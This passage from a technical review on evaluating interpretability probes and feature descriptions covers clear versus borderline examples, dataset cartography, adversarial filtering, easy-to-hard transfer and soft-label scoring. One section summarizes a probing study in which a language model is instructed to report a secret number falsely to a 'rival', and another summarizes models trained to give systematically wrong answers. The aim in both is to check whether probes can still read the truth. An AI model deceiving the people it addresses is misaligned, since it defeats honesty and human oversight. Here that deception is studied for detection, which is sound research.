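Descriptions from the strongest examples were better at ruling out texts that didn't activate the feature, but scored lower on average in both tests. All the descriptions became less accurate for weaker activations, and those from the strongest examples did so fastest. The researchers point out that a test using only the strongest activations would have missed this. Two features show that neither way of choosing examples is always better:

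| Feature | Test | Description from strongest examples | Description from whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers | Detection | 74% | 93% |
| Buffers | Fuzzing | 80% | 95% |
| Food | Detection | 89% | 54% |
| Food | Fuzzing | 89% | 57% |

For the first feature, the strongest examples suggested "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects. The full range also included "buff", meaning an enthusiast, and the television character Buffy. For the second feature, the strongest examples were clearly about food, often leftovers. The language model missed this when given examples from the whole range, and its vague description about prepositions and articles was barely better than guessing.

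Strongly activating examples can help a researcher find a description, even if they are a poor test of it. A researcher could write one description from the strongest examples and another from the full range of activations, then score both on the full range. Scoring the first description this way is like training a classifier on easy items and reporting its accuracy on all items.

### Features that miss clear examples

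A feature can also stay inactive on texts that closely resemble its strongest examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, including the ten that activated it most strongly, and asked it to write ten similar ones. They then measured how many of the new texts activated the feature.

Most features did well, but of the 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 in an automated test, 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) to a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations don't seem to explain these failures. In a blind test, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it.

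A good description doesn't guarantee that a feature detects everything it describes, but a large majority of these features were fairly reliable on clear examples. Tian and colleagues began with 10,000 features but analyzed only 2,061, after removing those that were rarely active or often stopped responding when the researchers shortened the text. They acknowledge that this filtering may favor simpler features. The new texts also mainly imitated strong examples, so the results provide little evidence about faint or borderline ones.

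Description scores can also change with the examples used to compute them. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeatedly scored features from two language models, using a different random draw of activating texts each time. They then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that every feature kept its score across draws, and values below 0.5 count as poor. Across four scoring methods and both models, the estimates ranged from −0.08 to 0.35.

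Average scores stayed fairly stable across draws, which hid how much the top features changed. For three of the four methods, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Someone who picks a few features for their high scores may therefore be picking mostly features that scored well by chance.

This experiment used only strongly activating texts and random ones for its detection score, and it didn't compare strong activations with weak ones. Adding weaker examples would test the descriptions more fully, but the scores could still be unstable if the sample were small. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the scoring with newly drawn examples and report how many activating examples they used and how they chose them.

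## Training on easy, ambiguous and hard examples

Clear examples may be good training data even if they make a poor test set. Researchers have studied this by sorting a dataset by difficulty, training models on different parts of it and comparing the results. In most of these experiments they trained a whole language model, so the results are only indirect evidence about probes. In a few, they trained probes as well.

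### Dataset cartography

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, measured difficulty by following each example while a model learned from it. Training passes over the data several times, and each pass is called an epoch. After every epoch, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the example's label. If p₁ to p_E are these probabilities over E epochs, then

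confidence: μ = (p₁ + … + p_E) / E

variability: σ = √( ((p₁ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²) / E )

Confidence has an unusual meaning here, because a model that is certain of a different label has low confidence. Here are three film reviews with invented probabilities over five epochs:

| Review and its label | Probability of that label after each epoch | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
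| "I loved every minute" (positive) | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| "Not the disaster I had expected" (positive) | 0.20, 0.85, 0.35, 0.90, 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.28 | Ambiguous |
| "A complete waste of money" (positive, by mistake) | 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Hard to learn |

The researchers then plotted every example, with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical. Easy examples are at the top left of this map, hard ones at the bottom left and ambiguous ones on the right. Most examples in their datasets were easy.

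"Ambiguous" examples are those on which the model's predictions changed a lot during training, so a borderline example may not be ambiguous. If people are evenly split on a review and the model gives it a probability close to 0.5 after every epoch, its variability is almost zero and it doesn't count as ambiguous. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared the map with human judgments for part of SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence may or may not follow from the other. Annotators agreed more on examples with high confidence, but among examples with similar confidence, variability did little to predict how much they agreed.

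### Training on one third at a time

To find out which examples are most useful for learning, the researchers trained new copies of RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on different thirds of each dataset. They tested each copy on held-out examples from the same dataset and on a separate collection. The fullest results are for WinoGrande, in which a model fills a blank with one of two nouns. For example, it must choose between "roses" and "carnations" in a sentence saying that someone bought roses instead of carnations because the (blank) were more beautiful.

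| Training data | WinoGrande | Separate test (Winograd Schema Challenge) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Easiest third | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |
| Hardest third | 77.9% | 87.2% |

Models trained on the easiest third scored 3.9 points lower on WinoGrande than those trained on a random third, and 1.7 points lower on the separate test. Training on the most ambiguous third nearly matched training on the full dataset on WinoGrande and beat it on the separate test. For SNLI, its successor MultiNLI, and the question-answering dataset QNLI, the most ambiguous third came within 0.2 points of the full data on each dataset's own test and did 1.7 to 2.2 points better on separate tests. The researchers didn't report results for the easiest third of these three datasets.

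The ambiguous and hardest thirds probably overlap a lot. Very few WinoGrande examples are in the low-confidence corner of the map, so the third with the lowest confidence must include many with middling confidence, where variability tends to be highest. This overlap may be why the two subsets gave such similar results.

A small set of ambiguous examples wasn't enough to train on by itself. RoBERTa-large did no better than chance when trained on the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande or less, even after several restarts, although it did learn from random subsets of the same size. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the 17% subset with easy examples, the model learned, and it beat one trained on a random subset of that size on WinoGrande's own test. Its performance dropped again when they replaced too many.

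A small follow-up study found a bigger penalty for difficult training data. Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022), in *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, trained DistilRoBERTa, a smaller relative of RoBERTa, on parts of SNLI:

| Training data | Accuracy on SNLI's test set |
|---|---|
| Everything | 89.8% |
| Random third | 87.9% |
| Most ambiguous third | 88.9% |
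| Easiest third | 82.9% |
| Hardest third | 58.6% |
| A sixth easiest, a sixth most ambiguous | 88.1% |
| A sixth hardest, a sixth most ambiguous | 40.2% |

The easiest third again did worse than a random third, this time by five points. But the hardest third did far worse than in the original study, where RoBERTa-large reached 91.8% after training on the hardest third of the same dataset. Bishnu and Gondoputro suspect mislabeled examples, several of which they found by hand. The smaller model may also have needed more easy examples. The original study also tuned the training settings for each subset and reported the best of three runs for SNLI, which would hide an occasional failure. The last two rows fit the earlier finding about easy examples, since a small ambiguous subset was useful alongside easy examples but nearly useless alongside hard ones. SNLI has three labels, so guessing gives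 about 33%.

### Wrong labels among the hardest examples

Many of the hardest examples are mislabeled. Swayamdipta and colleagues showed this by flipping the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples, all from the easy region, and retraining. The flipped examples moved to the low-confidence part of the map. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to recognize flipped examples from their confidence alone, and ran it on the original data.

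It flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI. Two of the researchers relabeled samples of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabeled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%.

This is a fair reason to check the hardest examples before training a probe on them, but a weak reason to discard them all. The flagged examples make up about 3% of SNLI, or 9% of its hardest third, so deleting that third would mostly remove examples with correct labels. Removing the flagged examples from WinoGrande and retraining made little difference.

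### Pointwise usable information

Cartography scores the examples that a model trains on. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) proposes a score called pointwise V-information for held-out examples. It measures how much an example's text helps a given type of model predict the label.

The method trains two copies of the model. The first learns from the texts and their labels. The second learns from the same labels with every text left blank, so it can learn only how common each label is. For a new example, the score in bits is

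log₂ (probability of the label given the text) − log₂ (probability of the label given a blank)

Suppose three labels are equally common, so the second model gives each a probability of 1/3. If the first model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the score is log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.333 = 1.43 bits. A probability of 0.5 scores 0.58 bits, and a probability of 0.05 scores −2.74 bits. A negative score means the first model gave the correct label a lower probability with the text than the second model did without it.

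Ethayarajh and colleagues found that in all three datasets they studied, BERT began to make mistakes when an example's score fell to around 0.5 bits. With three equally common labels, this corresponds to a probability of about 0.47 for the correct label, roughly where another label can overtake it. On SNLI, different models' scores for the same examples correlated above 0.80. On CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.65, so an example's difficulty there depends much more on the model.

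A low score doesn't show why an example is difficult. "Cynthia chewed", which CoLA labels ungrammatical, had one of the lowest scores in the dataset, at −3.5 bits. BERT may have missed a real rule about the verb, the label may be a mistake, or speakers may disagree about the sentence. The researchers found that some of the lowest-scoring examples were mislabeled.

The score also works poorly for borderline examples because it depends on which label the dataset gives them. If a model gives a lukewarm review a 60% chance of being positive, and the two labels are equally common, the review scores 0.26 bits if its label is "positive" and −0.32 bits if its label is "negative".

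### Adversarial filtering

Some researchers discard the easy examples instead of the difficult ones. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) analyzes AFLite, an algorithm that does this using activations from a model that has had a little training on the task. AFLite repeatedly splits the examples at random, trains a linear classifier, much like a probe, on one part and records its predictions on the other. An example's predictability is the share of these predictions that are correct. AFLite removes the most predictable examples, then repeats the process until few predictable ones remain.

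AFLite is meant to remove examples that a model can solve with a shortcut, such as a word that happens to go with one label. It cut SNLI from 550,000 training examples to 182,000, and accuracy fell from 92% to about 62% when models were trained and tested on the filtered data. Le Bras and colleagues report that people still did well on the remaining examples.

Filtering the training data improved accuracy on some separate tests. One of them, HANS, has sentence pairs that share many words although the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. RoBERTa-large's accuracy on three types of these pairs rose from 88% to 94%, from 28% to 46% and from 22% to 39%. On other tests the changes were mostly small, and some were negative. In the WinoGrande experiment, training on a third of the data chosen by AFLite gave 76.8% accuracy on the dataset's own test and 86.6% on the separate one. These scores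 were better than those from a random third of the data but slightly worse than those from the most ambiguous third.

Keeping only the test examples that a model gets wrong understates a probe's ability, the opposite of what a confidence filter does. In the toy model of film reviews, the probe classifies 74.7% of all reviews correctly. Its accuracy would be 0% if a researcher kept only the reviews it gets wrong, and 67% if the researcher kept only those that a second model, with the same skill but unrelated noise, gets wrong. The understatement is greatest when the tested model also did the filtering.

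Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found much the same with real data. They filtered the test sets of four language tasks with AFLite, using activations from each of 18 models. Most of the models scored 80% to 90% on the full MultiNLI test. On the examples left after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Models built on the same pretrained model as the filter did especially badly, and the ranking of the models depended on which one did the filtering.

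AFLite also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which annotators disagreed. A low score on a test set filtered this way may therefore come from disputed labels, so it can't be treated as a correction of the inflated score on clear examples.

### From easy questions to harder ones

Researchers who train on easy data can point to evidence that it carries over well to harder questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared models trained on easy questions with models trained on hard ones, and tested both on hard questions. They measured the share of the benefit of hard training data that easy data recovered:

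(accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training)

If a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly without training, 58% after training on easy data and 60% after training on hard data, easy data provides 80% of the benefit of hard data. The table shows results for Llama-2-70b, which learned from eight or ten worked examples in its prompt. The margins are 95% intervals.

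| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Benefit recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| Science and math (MMLU) | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

The ARC result is strong. The other three intervals are very wide, and the one for StrategyQA includes zero, so although 70% to 100% summarizes the estimates reasonably well, the data don't rule out much lower values. The share of the benefit recovered also shrank as the difficulty gap between the prompt and test questions grew. On college questions, prompting with eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the benefit, and third-grade questions recovered 57%.

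Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has. To test whether the examples merely taught the answer format, they used trivially simple questions in the same format. Accuracy still varied with example difficulty, so format wasn't the whole explanation.

They also trained linear probes on the model's activations. Recovery varied with the training method, and they describe it as consistently high for prompting and fine-tuning, so the 70% to 100% range should not be applied to probes. When hard questions cost twice as much to label as easy ones, probes trained on easy questions did better on hard questions, more often than not, than probes trained on hard questions with the same labeling budget. Easy questions also worked better for training the science and math probe when annotators mislabeled at least 10% of them and mislabeled hard questions at twice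 the rate of easy ones.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence about probes. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appeared. On addition problems, for example, the models learned to accept a sum for Bob if its first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. To succeed, a probe had to work both on harder questions and on a model that was giving wrong answers.

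The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's wrong labels reached 0.53, and one trained with correct labels on Alice's questions reached 0.87, so the best probe recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores. Ordinary logistic-regression and mean-difference probes recovered 68% and 69%. When the researchers trained and tested on questions of every difficulty, the best probe recovered 89%. The gap between 89% and 75% is a rough estimate of how much performance the probe loses when it is trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones.

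The difficulty of the "hard" questions varied by dataset. The researchers ranked sums by the size of the smaller number, cities by population, books by how many readers had rated them, and text by how badly other language models predicted the answer. City population barely predicted the models' mistakes, so the hardest quarter of those questions may not have been much harder. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the experiment on Mamba, a model with a different architecture, and reports AUROCs above 0.70 for probes trained on easy questions.

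One of the datasets consists of product reviews from Amazon Polarity, labeled positive or negative. The best type of probe recovered 92% of the difference on this dataset, which implies an AUROC of about 0.97 on the hardest quarter of the reviews. That's impressive for a probe trained on the easiest quarter. But Amazon Polarity leaves out every three-star review, so although the probe did well on reviews that other models found difficult, it wasn't tested on those whose writers were undecided.

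### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments give less reason to expect models to generalize well when training and test questions differ greatly in difficulty. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) collected thousands of language models' answers to questions from six benchmarks. They estimated each question's difficulty, β, and each model's ability, θ, by assuming that the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)). They then divided each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models on one group at a time and tested them on the others.

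Training on one group of questions helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below its level before training. For one Qwen model, training on the easiest questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, helped with other easy questions but not with the harder half. On ARC, by contrast, training on any group made almost no difference to accuracy on the others.

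Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier work overestimated transfer because it used two or three broad levels of difficulty, based on human judgments. Their own difficulty scores often correlated only weakly with such judgments. The correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH, a set of harder math problems. A grade-8 question may therefore be easy for a model, in which case the difference in difficulty between training and test questions in the earlier studies was smaller than it appeared.

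The two studies also make different comparisons. Hase and colleagues asked whether easy training data is nearly as good as hard data, while Kordi and colleagues asked whether training on a distant level is better than no training at all. Fine-tuning changes every weight in the model and can damage abilities it already has, especially when a group is small (each ARC group has 117 questions), whereas training a probe leaves the model unchanged. The hardest group also consists of questions on which most models' answers were marked wrong, so it probably contains more than its share of answer-key errors. For these reasons, the fall below the untrained score is weak evidence about probes, though a widening gap may well affect them too.

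Poulis and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They trained truth probes on two-city lists and tested them on five-city lists. The probes' improvement over an AUROC of 0.5 was only about 22% of that achieved by probes trained on the longer lists. Asking the model whether each statement was correct helped probes for simple arithmetic transfer to simple facts, but it didn't solve the problem with harder statements. The figure in the Alice and Bob experiment was 75%, which may be because adding larger numbers is still the same kind of task, whereas the longer lists require counting.

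Two 2026 studies used other training methods, and both found some transfer. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, training on simple planning problems improved performance on more complex ones for every method except ordinary fine-tuning, though scores fell as complexity rose. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* tested on-policy distillation, in which a model generates answers and learns from a stronger model's feedback on them. Training on grade-school math problems and training on very hard ones both helped a lot, with final average scores less than two points apart, but models trained on a mix of difficulties generally did better than either.

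### Why hard is not borderline

Every question in these transfer experiments has an answer that the researchers treat as correct. "17 × 24 = 408" is hard to check in your head but true, whereas "The film was fine" is easy to understand, but more effort won't settle whether it is positive or negative. Hase and colleagues tested only questions that people had labeled reliably, and they warn that the results may not extend to cases that nobody can label reliably. Transfer from easy arithmetic to hard arithmetic shows that a probe can find the right answer in more difficult conditions, but not that it gives intermediate scores to intermediate cases.

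The evidence therefore justifies an easy training set better than an easy test set. Hase and colleagues could measure how much accuracy was lost by training on easy questions only because they kept hard questions in the test. Accuracy was also lower on harder questions by nearly every measure of difficulty they used, so a test of only easy questions would have overstated the models' ability regardless of how they were trained. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's text classifier showed the same pattern with disputed items.

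The case for training on easy examples assumes that they teach the probe the right distinction. Schwarz trained probes for harmful requests on two very clear classes that also differed in topic. The probes did badly on matched pairs, and more examples of the same kind would not have helped.

A probe trained on clear examples can also rank borderline cases correctly but give them probabilities that are too extreme. In the toy model with ρ = 0.7, 69% of all reviews with a score of 0.5 are positive. Among those that remain after a filter removes everything within one standard deviation of neutral, 86% are positive. A well-fitted probe would give a review with that score a 69% probability of being positive if its training data included lukewarm reviews, and 86% if it didn't. Both probes have the same AUROC and a threshold at zero, so neither accuracy nor AUROC would reveal the difference.

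## How to test a probe on borderline inputs

To find out whether a probe is overconfident about lukewarm reviews, a researcher has to test it on them and score its probabilities as well as its labels. Most of this takes little effort if the researcher still has the reviews, but collecting enough human judgments to know how lukewarm each one is takes much more.

### Keeping what the filter removes

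For every item, the researcher should save the text, each annotator's vote or the judge model's score, and the name of any filter that removed the item. This adds a few columns to the data file. The researcher can then report how many items each filter removed and release those items with the rest. If the text is private or dangerous, releasing only the votes and probe scores still lets other people redo much of the analysis.

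The counts matter because they vary widely between datasets. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset for detecting sarcasm in Yoruba, three annotators disagreed on 16.1% of the items. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports disagreement on 48.7% of the training posts in HateXplain, where annotators label posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Keeping only unanimous items would remove about a sixth of Yor-Sarc and about half of HateXplain's training posts. It would also change HateXplain's mix of classes, since annotators disagreed on 67.9% of offensive test posts but only 35.5% of normal ones.

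Next, the researcher tests the existing probe, without retraining it, on the full set. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how misleading retraining can be. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B a secret number, 0 or 1, and told it to report the number truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Using many versions of these instructions, Jayabahu trained probes to read the number in conversations with allies and tested them on conversations with rivals. For one version, a probe retrained on that version had an AUROC of 0.080 on rival conversations, while a frozen probe trained on another version had 0.986. Both probes had classified every new ally conversation correctly.

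With allies, the true number always matches the prescribed answer, so you can't tell from the training data which one a probe has learned. A correctness filter also creates this problem.

Training on both kinds of conversation fixed the problem in Jayabahu's game. For a Gemma model that always lied to rivals, AUROC rose from 0.006 to 1.000, although the new probes also had about twice as much training data. A bad score on the restored items therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. A second probe trained on unfiltered data is worth reporting separately.

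### Loosening the filter in steps

The result of a single before-and-after comparison depends on where the researcher set the filter. It is better to start with the strictest filter, loosen it in steps, and plot accuracy and AUROC against the share of items kept. This requires only the saved scores, with no new labels or model runs.

The table uses the toy model of film reviews to show what to look for. It compares the same probe (ρ = 0.7) on two sets of reviews. Sentiment follows a bell curve in the first set and forms two clusters, very positive and very negative, in the second.

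| Reviews dropped | Bell curve: share kept | Bell curve: accuracy | Two clusters: share kept | Two clusters: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1.5 of neutral | 13% | 96.4% | 84% | 97.6% |
| Within 1 of neutral | 32% | 91.7% | 98% | 96.5% |
| Within 0.5 of neutral | 62% | 84.2% | 99.9% | 96.1% |
| None | 100% | 74.7% | 100% | 96.1% |

The two results are almost the same under the strictest filter but differ by 21 points with no filter. A nearly flat curve is good evidence that filtering had little effect on the score, while a steep one means that the reported score depends mostly on the cutoff.

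Loosening the filter gradually requires a graded measure, such as annotator agreement or a judge's score. For a correctness filter, the researcher can use the margin by which the model favors the right answer, and lower the threshold below zero to include examples the model gets wrong. Sorting examples by the probe's own confidence gives a different curve, which shows whether the probe's uncertainty predicts its errors.

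Each point on the curve still mixes clear items with less clear ones, so results are easier to interpret when reported separately for each band of agreement. Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT to classify HateXplain posts, and it was right on 80.1% of the posts with unanimous labels and 57.9% of the disputed ones. The overall accuracy of 69.1% is about 11 points from both. Part of the gap arises because disagreement among annotators limits the accuracy any classifier can reach, so a low score on disputed posts needs a different kind of test before it can be attributed to the classifier.

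### Scoring items with no single right label

For disputed items, the usual solution is to compare the probe's probability with the soft label. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) splits a dataset in two, scoring the agreed items against the majority label and the disputed ones against the full distribution of human answers. One edition of a regular competition on annotator disagreement, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), went further and used only soft metrics.

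The simplest such metric is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) points out that the score works for any label between 0 and 1 and is lowest when the prediction equals the label. Log loss takes the penalty that logistic regression minimizes in training and averages it over the votes.

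Suppose 60% of annotators call a review positive and 40% call it negative. A confident probe gives it a 95% chance of being positive, and a hedged one gives 60%. Against the soft label, the confident probe scores (0.95 − 0.60)² = 0.1225 and the hedged one scores 0. The researcher can also score each vote separately and take the average. For the confident probe, this is 0.6 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.95 − 0)² = 0.3625. The table adds a third probe that leans slightly the wrong way:

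| Predicted chance of "positive" | Matches the majority? | Brier score against soft label | Brier score against votes | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Yes | 0.1225 | 0.3625 | 1.23 |
| 60% | Yes | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.67 |
| 45% | No | 0.0225 | 0.2625 | 0.72 |

Judged by accuracy, the first two probes are equally good and the third is wrong, but the third estimates how people vote much better than the first does. The two Brier columns always differ by 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4), the part of the score that comes from people disagreeing. Log loss penalizes extreme confidence more heavily than the Brier score does. A prediction of 99.9% would raise log loss to 2.76 but the Brier score against the soft label only to 0.16, so a few very overconfident predictions can dominate an average log loss.

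A probe's raw output may not be a meaningful probability. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, the average gap between the probes' confidence and their accuracy was 0.341. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores on held-out data, reduced the gap to 0.135. The held-out data should include borderline items, or the rescaled probabilities will still be too extreme for those items.

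A probe can get a good Brier score without distinguishing between borderline inputs. If every soft label in a borderline set lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a probe that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.01 or better. So the researcher should also calculate a rank correlation and plot the probe's average output against the share of annotators who said yes, which gives a flat line if the output is always 0.5.

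Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found that these measures can reveal differences that accuracy misses. The study trained a small language model on ChaosNLI, the sentence-pair dataset with 100 annotators per item, and tested it on new items:

| Training labels | Accuracy | Brier score against soft labels | Correlation between model and human uncertainty |
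|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76.9% | 0.118 | 0.49 |
| Majority vote, with 30% of the probability spread evenly | 77.4% | 0.095 | 0.46 |
| Soft labels | 77.8% | 0.079 | 0.64 |

Making every training label less certain by the same amount improved the Brier score, but only training on the real votes helped the model learn which items people dispute. Kohli trained the whole model, so the gains for a probe may be smaller. An earlier study cited in the paper trained a small network on frozen embeddings, which is closer to probing, and reported a correlation of only 0.28.

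Muhumuza and colleagues were more pessimistic about soft labels because training on them left accuracy on disputed posts at 57.7%. But accuracy against the majority vote of three people doesn't measure whether the model's probabilities are well hedged. The model's average confidence when it confused "hateful" and "offensive" posts did fall, from 0.71 to 0.65, which is the kind of improvement soft labels should bring.

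Training a logistic-regression probe on soft labels takes almost no extra work. The researcher either enters each item once per vote, with that vote as its label, or uses the soft label directly in the loss. An item with a soft label of 0.6 then stops shifting the weights once the probe gives it a probability of 0.6, instead of continuing to push that probability toward 1.

### Writing borderline items

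A researcher who collected only clear examples has no discarded items to restore. Matched pairs, like the requests that exposed Schwarz's false alarms, can make the test harder, but both requests in a pair usually have a clear label. A graded series adds cases that fall between two clear ones.

Each sentence in this series begins "When Dana found that her flatmate had eaten her lunch again, she…". Suppose annotators choose between "annoyance" and "anger". The figures are invented:

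| Ending | Annotators choosing "anger" | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sighed and made herself some toast." | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| "shut the fridge harder than she needed to." | 10% | 15% | 3% |
| "left a curt note on his door and ignored him all evening." | 45% | 48% | 4% |
| "called him a thief and told him to stay out of her sight." | 80% | 75% | 97% |
| "screamed at him and hurled the empty box at the wall." | 98% | 95% | 98% |

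Both probes match the majority on all five sentences. On the first and last sentences alone, B looks slightly better. Over all five, A has a Brier score of 0.002 and B has 0.040, because B's output jumps from annoyance to anger while people's judgments shift gradually.

The model itself may represent the two emotions as separate categories, in which case that jump isn't a fault in the probe. The jump could also come from the logistic curve, which turns evenly spaced scores into near-certainties if it is steep enough. The researcher should also plot the raw scores and compare the distances between the activations of neighboring sentences, as Cacioli did for numbers.

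The sentences describe what Dana does and never name an emotion. Changing an adverb, from "slightly angry" to "somewhat angry", would be easier but might make little difference to the model. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), a language model translated ten intensity words into numbers but gave only five different typical values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all got 0.50.

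*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) offers ready-made test material in the form of short stories without emotion keywords at two intensities, such as irritation that builds over a workday and rage at a betrayal. It also includes vivid but emotionally neutral stories, which help detect a probe that responds to rich description instead of emotion. The paper proposes, but does not run, a test of whether activations grow with intensity. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) describes a similar design for other concepts, in which a classifier is trained on texts with either no clues about a concept or the full number, then frozen and applied to texts at seven clue levels to see whether its response rises smoothly or jumps.

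One series proves little, because the probe may be reacting to a word such as "screamed". A hundred series with different events would be much more convincing. If each series has five sentences and 20 annotators rate every sentence, they make 10,000 judgments, which takes about 28 hours of work at ten seconds per judgment.

A language model can draft the sentences, but its drafts may be easier than natural text. *CG-Probes* (2026) compared automated ratings of cancer patients' questions with ratings from oncologists, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Language models scored 0.94 to 0.99 on synthetic questions and 0.64 to 0.89 on real ones. The probes scored about the same on both (0.63 and 0.65 on one measure), so the problem doesn't affect every method. A borderline test should still include some natural text.

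"Dana's flatmate ate her lunch at noon" expresses neither annoyance nor anger. For undefined items like this, annotators should be able to answer "neither" and the probe should be able to abstain. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a separate set of labeled statements to turn a multi-class probe's raw scores into a probability for each class. Such a probe could give the Dana sentence a 90% chance of "neither" and split a borderline sentence evenly between the two emotions. The test should report separately how often the probe abstains on undefined items and on other items, since a probe that always abstains would score perfectly on the undefined ones.

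### Comparing the probe with simpler methods

A text-only classifier shows how much of a probe's score the words alone could explain. Tsatsos trained three logistic regression classifiers with the same data splits as the probe: one on single words, one on single words plus adjacent pairs, and one on strings of three to five characters. A fourth classifier used only the number of characters in the prompt. Tsatsos used the best of the four as the baseline. This takes minutes on an ordinary computer.

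The gap between a probe and a text classifier varies a lot by concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a sentiment probe had an AUROC of 0.97 and a text classifier had 0.83, probably because the classifier counts words and so handles phrases like "not bad" poorly. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a text classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probes for one model and within 0.03 to 0.08 for another.

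On very clear items, the text classifier may be so close to perfect that a probe can't do noticeably better. Borderline items usually contain fewer giveaway words, so the gap between the probe and the classifier is more informative there. Papers should report this gap separately for each band of agreement.

If a judge model supplied the labels, repeating the comparison with a second set of labels is also worthwhile. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a second set that matched the judge's labels on 87% of items. One probe's lead over the text classifier grew from 6.0 to 9.8 percentage points, so in this case the judge's labels had not created the lead.

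Another simple baseline is the model's own stated confidence. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared probes with this baseline on the half of the items about which each model was most confident. On one set of true and false statements, logistic-regression probes did better than the models' own answers for all 15 models. This is a sensible test of whether a probe can catch confident mistakes, but it leaves out the half most likely to contain borderline items. Researchers interested in those items should run the comparison on both halves.

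### Two proposals for finding difficult items

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) proposes testing probes on images that lack a concept's usual surroundings. The researchers trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, on the image classifier ResNet-50. Ordinary logistic-regression probes were right on 82.9% of normal photographs. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with random ones, accuracy fell to 55.1%, barely better than guessing. They call accuracy on these altered images hard accuracy.

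They also collected photographs without horses that a horse probe had wrongly flagged, trained a second probe to detect those, and did the same for the other objects. Although trained without any examples of their object, the new probes still detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. Presumably the flagged photographs showed the same kinds of surroundings.

Some of the drop to 55.1% may come from objects looking odd on random backgrounds. A probe trained to match the object's location fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%, so the altered images didn't sharply reduce accuracy for every method, although this probe also started with lower accuracy. A horse on a beach is still clearly a horse, so hard accuracy measures how much a probe relies on context, not how it handles borderline cases. The result also doesn't transfer directly to language models.

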